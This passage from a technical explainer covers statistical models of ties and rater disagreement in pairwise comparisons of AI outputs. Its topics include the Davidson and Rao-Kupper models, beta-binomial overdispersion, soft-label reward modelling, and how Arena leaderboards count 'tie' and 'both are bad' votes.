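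The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models differ in how the 80 ties would divide if raters had to choose. Davidson's model follows Luce's axiom, so the ties divide like the other votes, with 58% going to A. Rao-Kupper is a threshold model, in which raters record a tie when they perceive little difference between A and B. That small difference is only slightly more likely to favor A, so about 52% of the ties go to A. Counting each tie as half a win for each side splits them evenly.

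A team could test this by giving only some raters a no-preference option, but it would need far more than 500 raters in each group to distinguish 58% from 52%.

The choice of model hardly affects the evidence that A is at all better. Each of the five leads is about 1.8 times its standard error, as long as the calculation for half wins uses the right variance.

Scoring ties as half wins also implicitly assumes how many ties there should be. Edwards shows that it corresponds to a Davidson model with ν fixed at 2 and its log-strengths halved. Each judgment then works like two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, with a tie when each item wins one. If A wins 55% of such comparisons, the 200 judgments should include about 60 wins for A, 99 ties and 41 wins for B. The actual counts of 70, 80 and 50 don't fit well (chi-square 7.4 with one degree of freedom, p = 0.007).

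Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, accept counting a tie as half a win for each side as a practical way to estimate strengths, but not to estimate the probability of each outcome. Half wins can also bias the strengths. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who record a tie whenever the difference is below a threshold. Splitting these ties evenly between the two sides biased the results, and the guide says that removing the bias would require a model of the ties.

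Edwards also objects to Davidson's model because its strength estimates for a single pair don't depend on the ties. If one player beats another 48 to 24 with no draws, the estimated strength ratio is 2. If the score is instead 32 wins to 8 with 32 draws, the ratio is 4, even though both players have the same points as before, counting each draw as half a point. Edwards argues that many draws should make two players look more alike, and proposes estimating the strengths from points first and the tie parameter afterwards.

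In the running example, with 8,000 ties instead of 80, Davidson's lead for A would still be 0.34, although hardly anyone would have a preference. Rao-Kupper would reduce the lead only to 0.17, while counting ties as half wins would reduce it to 0.005. Davidson's estimate still correctly describes how the votes divide among people who name a winner, but anyone who reads it as a measure of how much users would gain from A also needs to see the tie rate.

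Results from one pair can't show whether the Davidson, Rao-Kupper or 2-AC model is right. Because the three shares add up to 100%, only two can vary freely, and each model has two parameters with which to fit them perfectly. The half-win method failed its test only because it has a single parameter.

### How ties fall off as items grow apart

With several pairs, a team can check how quickly the tie rate falls as one item becomes more strongly preferred. The table keeps the tie parameters from the running example and shows how often a more lopsided pair would tie.

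| Stronger item's share of decisive judgments | Davidson | 2-AC | Rao-Kupper |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 75% | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| 90% | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| 99% | 12% | 9% | 4% |

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models are almost indistinguishable until one item wins at least 90% of decisive judgments. At 90%, a team that already knew the tie parameters would still need about 800 judgments of one pair to tell them apart. At 99%, it would need only about 130. Once ties are rare, a hundredfold increase in the stronger item's odds of winning makes ties about ten times rarer under Davidson and about a hundred times rarer under Rao-Kupper.

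So a team that wants to choose between the models should include some very unequal pairs, such as a current system against a much older one. These comparisons are a poor use of money for ranking, since the winner is predictable.

A classic data set illustrates how hard the choice can be. Agresti reprints a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. Combining the grades for each side leaves ten pairs with 30 judgments each, including 43 ties. Fitted to these counts, Davidson's model has a chi-square of 10.0 and Rao-Kupper has 10.1, both with 15 degrees of freedom, so both fit well. (The same secretaries judged every pair, so the test is only a rough guide.)

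In the most lopsided pair, ribbon 3 beat ribbon 4 by 26 to 1 with 3 ties. The Davidson model predicts 2.8 ties for this pair and the Rao-Kupper model predicts 2.1. Both models put the five ribbons in the same order, so someone who only needs the order could use either. The gap between the best and worst ribbons is 2.6 under Davidson and 2.2 under Rao-Kupper.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 tournament chess games between players of similar rating and found that draws were more common when both players were stronger, even with the gap between them held fixed. The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models use only the gap, so they predict the same draw rate for two beginners as for two grandmasters the same distance apart.

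Glickman lets the tie parameter depend on the players' average strength, and this fitted 24,888 games from the US Chess Open much better. For two evenly matched players of average strength, with no advantage from moving first, the model predicts draws in 24% of games. For two players who are each two units stronger, it predicts 28%. (Glickman gives 49%, but the paper's own formula and estimates give 28%.)

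AI systems could show the same pattern, since two strong models will both answer most factual questions correctly. A team can check for it by plotting the tie rate against the average strength of each pair, using only pairs with similar gaps in strength.

### Whether the win odds stay constant

The other check is to change how often raters record ties while keeping the pair the same. Davidson's model predicts that the odds of a win against a loss will stay the same. In a threshold model, these odds move further from even as the threshold rises, because only raters with clearer impressions still name a winner.

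Suppose A gets 75% of the votes under forced choice, and a no-preference option then draws 40% of the answers. The models predict different results:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share of decisive judgments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson (ν = 1.54) | 45% | 40% | 15% | 75% |
| Rao-Kupper (θ = 3) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 83% |

With 500 raters in each group, a team would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise that Rao-Kupper predicts. The team could also let both groups declare ties but tell only one group that ties are welcome.

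The comparison assumes that the tie option changes only the threshold. If raters also stop reading early because the option is available, their impressions become noisier, which would lower A's share again and could make Davidson's model look right by accident.

### Position, raters and prompts

Both models can include a preference for the output shown first. Let x be 1 when A comes first and −1 when B does. Replacing d with d + bx adds a position effect b. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes this as an intercept in the ordered regression.

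Suppose that, in the running example, A was shown first in half of the 200 judgments. In that half, A won 40, B won 20 and 40 were ties. When B was shown first, each won 30 and 40 were again ties. Davidson's model estimates A's lead as ln(40/20) = 0.69 when A is first and ln(30/30) = 0 when B is first. The average of the two, 0.35, estimates A's real lead, and half their difference, also 0.35, estimates the advantage of being shown first. Pooling all the judgments gives a lead of 0.34, so balancing the order had already removed nearly all of the bias. A team that always showed A first would have estimated a lead of 0.69, twice the real one.

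Position effects vary by setting. Among evenly matched chess players of average strength, Glickman estimates that White wins 54.5% of decisive games. Linacre reprints results from a trial of four anaesthetic creams in which patients preferred the first cream in 38 comparisons and the second in 38, with 13 ties.

Raters may also have different thresholds, and you can't tell this from their tie rates alone. In an invented example from Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff's companion, 100 women and 100 men compare two products. Both groups record 20 ties, but the women split 60 to 20 on the rest and the men 70 to 10. The 2-AC fit gives a threshold of 0.42 for the women and 0.54 for the men. The men perceived a larger difference between the products, which should have led to fewer ties, so a higher threshold is needed to explain the same number. The gap between the two thresholds could easily be chance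 (p = 0.38), so one threshold for both groups is enough.

Pooling raters who tie at different rates does limited harm if they agree about the items. Under Davidson's model, a rater's ν doesn't affect the odds of one item winning rather than losing, so the pooled odds are also correct. Under the Rao-Kupper model, if half the raters never tie, the other half have θ = 3, and the true lead is 1.10, fitting a single threshold gives a lead of 1.03, about 6% too low.

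Differences between prompts are more serious, because easy prompts produce more ties and also smaller leads. A team can give each type of prompt its own lead and tie parameter if it has enough judgments of each type. Individual systems may also need their own tie parameters. Butler and Whelan describe a version of Davidson's model that replaces ν with √(ν_Aν_B), motivated by evidence that some chess players draw more often than others after allowing for their opponents.

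### Ties that have nothing to do with the difference

Some ties, such as those from inattention, don't depend on how far apart the outputs are. To allow for them, suppose that a fraction q of judgments are ties whatever the strengths, and that one of the models above describes the rest:

P(tie) = q + (1 − q) × P(tie in the model)

P(A wins) = (1 − q) × P(A wins in the model)

In the running example, q could be anything from 0 to 40%. The Davidson lead stays at 0.34 across that range, but the Rao-Kupper lead rises from 0.24 when q is zero to 0.27 at 20% and 0.34 at 40%. In a threshold model, a tie is evidence that the outputs seemed close, so the model should ignore ties from raters who weren't reading, which carry no information about the outputs.

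q can be estimated from very lopsided pairs, though not from a single pair. If raters still record ties on 15% of pairs in which one answer is obviously wrong, few of those ties can come from a perceptual threshold. Ties also fall off slowly in Davidson's model as pairs become more lopsided, so a good fit for Davidson may mean that the data follow Rao-Kupper with some careless ties mixed in. Pairs with an obvious winner can separate the two explanations, because a rater who is paying attention should almost never tie on them. Placebo pairs also help. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) fits 2-AC to placebo and real pairs together.

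Careless raters also record false wins. If a fraction e of judgments are random clicks on three buttons, those clicks add e/3 to each outcome's share. If e is 10%, an output that careful raters never prefer would win about 3% of the time. Fitting either the threshold or the Davidson model would then underestimate the quality gap, because those wins would count as evidence of the output's quality.

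A more elaborate approach models whether there is a verdict separately from which side wins. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) does this for AI judges that compare two texts and list the features on which the texts differ. The judge may not mention a feature, which is much like a tie on that feature. In the model, the probability of a mention rises with the size of the difference, and each feature has its own baseline because a judge may mention some features more readily than others. If the judge mentions a feature, a Bradley-Terry formula with a position effect gives each text's probability of winning on it.

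Davidson's model has the same two-stage form. The odds of a verdict against a tie are (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2))/ν, and a verdict then goes to A with probability σ(d). Arnaudo and colleagues use d where Davidson has d/2, so the probability of a non-mention falls faster as d moves away from 0. A team can also fit the multiplier on d in these odds to its own data.

### Which ties the models can represent

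Threshold models attribute ties to differences too small for raters to notice, such as a single changed word in a thank-you note. Davidson's model can reproduce the same pattern of ties without assuming a reason for them.

All of the models also predict ties between equally good outputs, but at a fixed rate. With the running example's parameters, two equal systems tie 40% of the time. If half the prompts are simple factual questions that nearly always produce ties, and the other half are essay requests that rarely do, a single tie parameter can match the average tie rate but not the rate in either half.

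The models don't fit answers that are hard to weigh against each other. Suppose the kind answer and the thorough answer about Parkinson's disease split the decisive votes evenly, with 40% ties, and that adding the helpline to the kind answer produces a version that beats the old one in 90% of decisive judgments. Each model puts all the answers on one scale, so it predicts that the improved answer will also beat the thorough one in 90% of decisive judgments, with ties falling to between 24% and 29%. If raters still split evenly between the improved answer and the thorough one, and tie as often as before, a single scale of strength is wrong for these answers, and changing the tie parameter won't fix it.

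The basic models also can't distinguish ties between two bad answers from ties between two good ones. Lowering both strengths by the same amount changes none of the probabilities, so two useless answers get the same predictions as two excellent ones with the same gap in strength. Glickman's extension could make ties more common among weak pairs by reversing the sign of one coefficient. But it makes ties rise or fall steadily with average strength, whereas raters may record many ties both when two answers are excellent and when both are useless. Giving raters a separate "both are bad" option avoids that problem, because the team can then model the two kinds of tie separately.

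## Modelling disagreement among raters

Suppose 100 raters each compare outputs A and B once, must pick one, and split 50 to 50. All of them may be indifferent and picking at random. Or 50 may firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B, as could happen with the long and short answers about the necklace. Or every rater may form an opinion so unreliable that it favours A half the time, as could happen if they all skim two pieces of code.

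A team would respond differently in each case. It could treat the outputs as tied, serve the two groups differently, or look for more careful raters. But single forced choices can't show how many raters are indifferent, and Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that they can't distinguish opposed groups from random errors either. The team needs to ask the same raters again and let them record ties:

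| Explanation | Two raters disagree | One rater reverses on a repeat | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two opposed groups | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Random errors | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Repeated judgments identify the groups with opposing preferences, and a no-preference option separates indifference from error. The 100% figure is optimistic because many tasters state a preference even between identical samples.

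Real data will usually mix the three. Score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance between raters in the average score each would give over many repeats. Saravanan and colleagues show that

τ = 2 × (disagreement between raters − reversals by the same rater)

If 60% of choices go to A, two raters disagree 48% of the time. If raters reverse their own choices 30% of the time, τ is 0.36. It would be 0.96 if nobody reversed, so lasting differences between raters account for 0.36/0.96, or 38%, of the variation. With 100 raters, the reversal rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the margin of error for τ is at least 0.18.

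Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes disagreement look more stable than it is. Waiting a few days before repeating the question helps reduce this effect. In the study of chatbot memory, participants reversed 32% of their choices after three days. Even if different raters had disagreed half the time, τ could not have exceeded 0.36 in that study.

### Replicated tests and the beta-binomial model

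Food scientists often have each taster repeat a test several times to get more data from fewer people. They then need to know whether the tasters differ from one another by more than chance. The beta-binomial model gives each rater a personal probability of choosing A and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b. If a rater judges n times, the number of choices of A, X, has probability

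P(X = x) = C(n, x) × B(x + a, n − x + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The average probability is π = a/(a + b), the correlation between two judgments by the same rater is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), and

variance of X = nπ(1 − π)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect from the sample-size calculations. When ρ is 0, the model reduces to ordinary coin tosses with probability π. The software company SAS writes the correlation as the square of another parameter, so published values may use different definitions and not be directly comparable.

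*betabin*, Christensen's help page for sensory software, gives example data for 18 tasters who did six to ten tests each. Suppose these were choices between A and B. A won 84 of 166, or 51%, but the raters differed more than chance would predict. One chose A in none of ten judgments, and three chose it in nine of ten. Eleven of the 18 chose A at most twice or at least eight times, whereas coin tosses would produce about two such raters.

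To test for overdispersion, add up each rater's squared gap from the expected count, divided by the binomial variance:

χ² = Σ (x − nπ)² / [nπ(1 − π)] = 70

The chi-squared statistic is 70 with 17 degrees of freedom. Coin tosses would give about 17, so p is far below 0.001. The variance is 70/17, or about 4.1, times the binomial value. Raters made an average of 9.2 judgments each, so ρ is about (4.1 − 1)/(9.2 − 1) = 0.38, and a and b are both about 0.8. A beta curve with both parameters below 1 is U-shaped, so most of these raters lean strongly one way or the other. The margin of error for A's 51% is about 15 percentage points, roughly twice the 8 points it would be if the votes were independent.

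Pooling repeated tests can also hide a difference. In an example from Linander, 15 tasters each do 12 tetrad tests, where guessing is right a third of the time. Thirteen get between two and six right, and the other two get 10 and 11. Pooling gives 70 correct out of 180, which isn't significant (p = 0.07). A beta-binomial model that doesn't let anyone's probability of a correct answer fall below the guessing rate gives p = 0.0004, because two people are very unlikely to score that high by luck. A separate test for overdispersion gives p = 0.0003.

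In a discrimination test, pooling makes the p-value too large in this example, but the risk of a false positive stays correct. If the products are identical, everyone is guessing, so there is no overdispersion. This does not hold for a preference test, because people can be evenly divided overall and still have strong individual preferences. A small panel may then happen to include more people from one side, and pooling their repeated votes produces false positives.

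The beta-binomial test can be too conservative in small studies. Linander reports that with 20 tasters doing two tests each, a test meant to give 5% false positives gives only about 1%. Overdispersion can also depend on the design. *The beta-binomial* (2018) used four experiments with 200 consumers each to compare larger samples with few replications to smaller samples with many. As the samples grew, overdispersion tended to rise when the products were very similar and fall when they were less similar. This is a reason for a team to estimate ρ from its own data.

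### Separate effects for raters and prompts

A taster repeats the same comparison, but a rater of AI outputs usually moves on to another prompt. If each rater gets a different batch of prompts, a high ρ may come from the batches instead of the raters. A model with separate effects can distinguish the two, provided that raters share some prompts:

log-odds that rater i chooses A on prompt j = d + u_i + v_j

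Here d is A's overall lead, u_i is how much rater i leans towards A, and v_j is how much prompt j favours A. The model assumes that the rater effects u_i follow one normal distribution and the prompt effects v_j follow another, and it estimates the standard deviation of each.

Suppose d is 0.34 and the rater effects have a standard deviation of 1. On an average prompt, 95% of raters choose A between 17% and 91% of the time, and about 63% of all raters lean towards A. The team can report how many people would be better served by B as well as A's average win rate, which is all that pooled votes provide.

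Linander applies models like this to tasting and expresses the differences between people in d-prime units. A team can model ties by adding thresholds, as in ordered regression. It can also add an effect for each combination of rater and prompt, which would capture, for example, a nurse's dislike of one particular medical answer. The team can separate that effect from random error only if raters repeat the same comparison.

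All of this requires knowing which judgments came from the same person, but Pandita and colleagues point out that many evaluation data sets have only three to five ratings per item and no lasting rater identifiers. They resampled a set of toxicity ratings in which the same people judged each batch of 20 comments. They needed 2,500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy between two simulated models when their resampling accounted for the batches, but 500 seemed to be enough when it ignored them.

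### Weighting raters by reliability

If questions have right answers, a team can estimate how often each rater is correct and give the better raters more weight. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method starts with the majority answer for each item, estimates each rater's accuracy against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) cites later versions from 2010 and 2018.

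Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The careful rater says that A is correct, and the other two say B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand and the raters err independently, the odds for A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

So A is correct with a probability of 80%, even though it lost the vote.

The method goes wrong when raters differ in taste. Suppose seven raters consistently prefer short answers and three consistently prefer long ones. The majority always picks the short answer, so the model estimates that the three are nearly always wrong. It may count their votes for a long answer as evidence for the short one, since a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), an overview of how to combine people's judgments, notes that the right weights depend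 on the assumed model of raters' errors. The raters of the necklace answers may differ only in taste, in which case there are no errors to model.

### Groups of raters

A group model gives each group its own strengths for the outputs. If group g makes up a share w_g of raters, then

P(A beats B) = Σ w_g × σ(s_gA − s_gB)

The model can be fitted without knowing beforehand who belongs to which group, because membership can be inferred from a rater's judgments. Suppose half the raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. If someone chooses it in four of five comparisons, the odds that they belong to the first group are (0.8/0.2)³, or 64 to 1. If they have judged only one comparison and chose the longer answer, the odds are 4 to 1.

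Without rater identifiers, knowing exactly how raters split on every pair isn't enough to recover their rankings. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank three outputs A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C in the first, while they prefer C to B in the second. Only judgments linked to the same person show this difference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes a related point in a proof, where users with different preferences produce the same distribution of pairwise data as indifferent users.

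Rater identifiers may not be enough to recover groups of raters. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers did not yet fully understand when data can determine the groups in models of the Bradley-Terry type. A model with three groups may also fit well when tastes vary smoothly and there are no real groups. A team can hold out some of each rater's judgments and test whether the groups predict them better than a single rater effect does.

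Grouping people by age or country is simpler, but Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A developer can instead fit a separate reward model for each user. Kim and Choi (2026) warn in *To Go Far, Go Together* that even accurate models may serve some users badly, because some reward models are harder to use for training an AI system. Their evidence comes from simulations of both the users and the robots.

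### How little a small panel shows

Most preference data sets have too few raters per pair to show how opinion divides. If opinion is evenly split, three raters are unanimous 25% of the time. If 60% of people favour A, a majority of three raters chooses A 65% of the time, and a majority of five does so 68% of the time. It would take about 40 raters for the majority to choose A 90% of the time.

The table gives the probability that most people favour the winner, assuming that every possible split of opinion was equally likely before the vote.

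| Vote | Probability that most people favour the winner |
|---|---:|
| 2–1 | 69% |
| 3–0 | 94% |
| 3–2 | 66% |
| 4–1 | 89% |
| 5–0 | 98% |

A vote of 3–2 is slightly weaker evidence than 2–1, despite the extra raters. After a 2–1 vote, the share of people who favour the winner could be anywhere from 19% to 93% (a 95% interval). If the team expects most pairs to be close and uses a prior that puts most splits between 35% and 65%, the probability that most people favour the winner after that vote falls from 69% to 61%.

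Average agreement can mislead for the same reason. Halpern and colleagues report that the average share of raters on the majority side was 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of comparisons of Reddit summaries. But three raters choosing at random would average 75%, and four would average 69%. HelpSteer2 has about 3.5 raters per pair, so its 74% is close to chance. MultiPref's 63% is below chance, presumably because ties moved the shares towards one half. Only the Reddit figure, from 7.6 raters per pair, is clearly above the roughly 65% expected by chance.

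### Coding a panel that returns A, B and a tie

Suppose one rater chooses A, another chooses B and the third records a tie. There is no majority, so the team has to decide what to store. The table shows how common rules handle this panel and four others.

| Answers | Majority | A's share, ties dropped | A's share, ties as half votes | A / tie / B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A, tie, B | None | 50% | 50% | 33 / 33 / 33 |
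| Tie, tie, tie | Tie | None | 50% | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| A, tie, tie | Tie | 100% | 67% | 33 / 67 / 0 |
| A, A, tie | A | 100% | 83% | 67 / 33 / 0 |
| A, A, B | A | 67% | 67% | 67 / 0 / 33 |

Counting a tie as half a vote gives A the same 67% in a panel where nobody preferred B as in one where a third of the raters did. Dropping ties makes a single vote for A look like unanimous support, even if every other rater chose a tie. Only the three counts in the last column keep all the information, so a team should store those and calculate the other columns from them later. How to train on panels whose result is a tie depends on the loss function, which the section on reward models covers.

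If a training method accepts only one number, counting each tie as half a vote for each side is usually safer than dropping it, because this doesn't exaggerate agreement. A team can also add one imaginary vote for each side to allow for the small panel. A 3–0 vote then becomes 80% instead of 100%, and a 2–1 vote becomes 60%.

### Majority labels, vote shares and whole distributions

Developers usually reduce each panel to its majority answer before training a reward model. A vote of 2–1 and a vote of 3–0 then get the same label, and the loss pushes the winner's score up without limit in both cases. The alternative is to use the share of votes for A, p, as a soft label:

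loss = −p log σ(s_A − s_B) − (1 − p) log σ(s_B − s_A)

This loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals p. For a 2–1 vote, this happens when the scores differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on every vote as a separate example has the same effect, except that pairs with more raters get more weight. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when raters systematically disagree, the distribution of votes is the correct target and the majority label is a poor approximation to it.

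Soft labels also have a weakness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A small gap can therefore mean either that everyone finds the outputs similar or that people strongly disagree.

To separate these, a reward model can predict a mean and a variance for each output, with the variance describing how much people differ about it. If the rewards are independent and normal,

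P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Wins and losses alone can't determine the means and variances. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the win probabilities unchanged, and if two means are equal, the predicted win probability is 50% whatever the variances are.

Graded answers provide the missing information. Zhang and colleagues count a difference in reward below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose A and B have equal mean rewards. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences for one output or the other. Fang and colleagues instead add labels for whether each output is above a low and a high standard of quality.

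### What the training experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each data set. They measured how often the models agreed with individual raters and how well the models detected pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than a random pair without it, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

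| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, wins and losses only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded answers | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

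Keeping every vote didn't help the Bradley-Terry model find splits. This fits the objection to soft labels, since a small gap in scores also occurs when raters agree on a tie. The two models that used more detailed answers did better, and the one with graded answers lost no accuracy. Still, a score of 0.65 is far from perfect, and a developer who used it to remove divisive pairs would remove many others too.

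AI judges are also poor at detecting disagreement among people. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 76.0% of the MultiPref pairs that strongly divided raters, compared with 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed about the winner. A team that replaces a panel with one AI judge therefore can't expect it to return ties where people would be divided.

Fang and colleagues compared majority labels with vote shares on four data sets and found that neither was consistently more accurate. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, majority labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered it on the PPE-P benchmark from 59.3% to 57.1%. With HelpSteer3, a larger successor to HelpSteer2, vote shares gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks.

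Vote shares usually produced better probabilities than majority labels. On PPE-P, the average squared error of the MultiPref models' probabilities was 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-label model. When the researchers trained a small language model against these reward models, its quality, as measured by a separate reward model, declined faster with the majority-label model.

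Their own method, with the added quality labels, did best overall and scored up to 82.1% on RewardBench after training on MultiPref. However, the labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from those models' judgements of quality. The comparison doesn't show how much comes from modelling disagreement. Without the added labels, the mean-and-variance model did about as well as Bradley-Terry.

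Halpern and colleagues trained several reward models together, so that the share of models preferring A matches the share of raters who do. If 60% of people prefer A, a single model that always picks A has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, while five models, three of which pick A, have an error of zero. On four data sets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always picks the same response for a given pair. But this is a weak baseline, because a single model trained on vote shares could also predict 60%. The stronger reason for having several models is that a developer can train a different AI system with each one and let users choose.

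The clearest evidence for soft labels comes from images. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on 10,000 small pictures that many people had labelled. Compared with majority labels, soft labels cut the average log loss against people's answers from 0.73 to 0.51 and raised accuracy slightly, from 85.7% to 86.9%. With only five votes per picture, the loss with soft labels was 0.59. Training on one vote at a time, and changing the vote each round, reduced the loss to about 0.56. This method is easy to try with preference data, but the experiment had only five runs per setting, and preferences may behave differently.

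Results for text are mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studied arguments that leave a premise unstated. For the type that raters disputed most, the model found 60.8% of cases with majority labels and 70.6% with soft labels, but the training objective also changed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels and labels from individual raters had more effect on where predictions matched people than on how closely they matched overall. Its soft-label models detected disagreement only slightly better than a simple word-count method, by 0.01 to 0.08 on the scale Zhang and colleagues used.

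Another option is to predict each rater's answer separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes such a model for hate speech, with a shared language model and a separate output for each of 106 raters who had judged at least 50 training posts. Few preference data sets have both rater IDs and that many judgments per person.

### Noise to average out or values to keep

There is a good case for treating disagreement as noise when a question has a right answer. If raters disagree about whether a function returns the correct median, giving the broken function a label of 60% trains the model on their mistakes. Small panels also make vote shares unreliable. With three raters and a true split of 60 to 40, the observed share has a standard error of 28 percentage points, so a model trained to match it is mostly fitting chance variation.

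Most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had little to do with mistakes, so averaging can't correct them. Averaging only ensures that the larger group's preference wins every time, and training then strengthens that preference in the AI system.

Repeated judgments help show whether a disagreement lasts, but a lasting disagreement can still be a mistake. A rater who never tests code on lists of even length will approve the same broken function every time. Saravanan and colleagues therefore don't claim that every persistent disagreement reflects a difference in values. To determine whether one does, a team has to check the facts or ask raters for their reasons.

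The two views also imply different labels for the same votes. Suppose ten raters split 6 to 4 for A. If the question has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 80% of the time, the odds for A are (0.8/0.2)², or 16 to 1, so the label should be 94% for A. If the split reflects taste, the label should be about 60% for A, and the team should keep the raters' identities to look for groups with shared tastes. If most of the ten had no preference and chose only because they had to, the label should be a tie.

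A data set will usually contain all three kinds of pair, so a single rule will mislabel some of them. A team can sort the prompts first. For questions of fact, it can use expert checks or weight raters by reliability. For questions of taste, it can keep the vote shares and recruit more raters for the prompts that matter most. Labels can't settle whether a system should answer a dangerous request at all, so when raters disagree about that, the developer has to choose a policy. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split in opinion.

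## Ranking AI systems from votes that include ties

A leaderboard ranks many AI systems using votes that each compare only two. When a third of the votes are ties, the ranking can depend on how much a tie counts.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena counts only votes cast before the site reveals the two models' names towards its ranking, according to its *FAQ*. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, released 140,000 conversations with their votes. Each vote has one of four values: a win for model A, a win for model B, "tie" or "both_bad".

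Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that exclude some votes from the ranking. They remove votes on most copies of very common prompts (about 10% of votes), votes from conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%), and votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes, with extra terms for style. Arena gives less weight to each vote on a pair of AI models that appears often, so that a model's score doesn't depend on how often the site showed it. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a new model joins the leaderboard.

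Ratings of this kind usually follow the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A difference d in log-odds then becomes

rating difference = 400 × d / ln 10, or about 174d

Arena reports a raw rank and a rank spread next to each score. The raw rank is the model's place when models are sorted by score. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above this model's. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of this model's.

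LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the open-source software behind its leaderboards, includes an example ranking of ten models. OpenAI's o3 is fourth, with 1,079 points and an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Its rank spread runs from 2 to 9, so fourth place is only a best guess.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, regardless of how many "tie" votes they received. This rule is cautious. In the same example, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,098 points and an interval from 1,082 to 1,114, which overlaps with o3's. But the gap of 18.5 points is about 2.1 times its standard error if the two errors are independent, so the evidence that the preview is better is stronger than the overlap suggests. For comparing two particular models, the uncertainty of the difference between them is a better guide than overlap.

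### What "tie" and "both are bad" count for

According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena processed each draw as a simultaneous win and loss, which moves the two ratings closer together. This amounts to half a vote for each model. The current *FAQ*, the evaluation policy and the announcement of Arena-Rank don't state the weight of either a "tie" or a "both are bad" vote, so readers have to check the code to find it.

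Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which uses the same data, counts a tie as 0.5 for each model but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. A model with 30 wins, 10 losses, 60 ties and 100 "both are bad" votes would score 55% if both kinds of tie counted as half, but 30% under Stanford's coding. Its opponent would drop from 45% to 20%. Stanford's scores partly measure whether answers were good enough, which a ranking by preference leaves out. A model also scores lower under this coding if it gets harder prompts or more demanding voters, and Arena's voters became more demanding between 2023 and 2024.

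A tie can also affect the next vote. After each vote on LMArena, a visitor can continue the conversation with two new models. If the visitor chose a winner, both new models continue from the winning answer. After a "tie" or "both are bad" vote, each new model continues from the previous answer on its own side, so a mistake in one of those answers carries over to only one of the new models.

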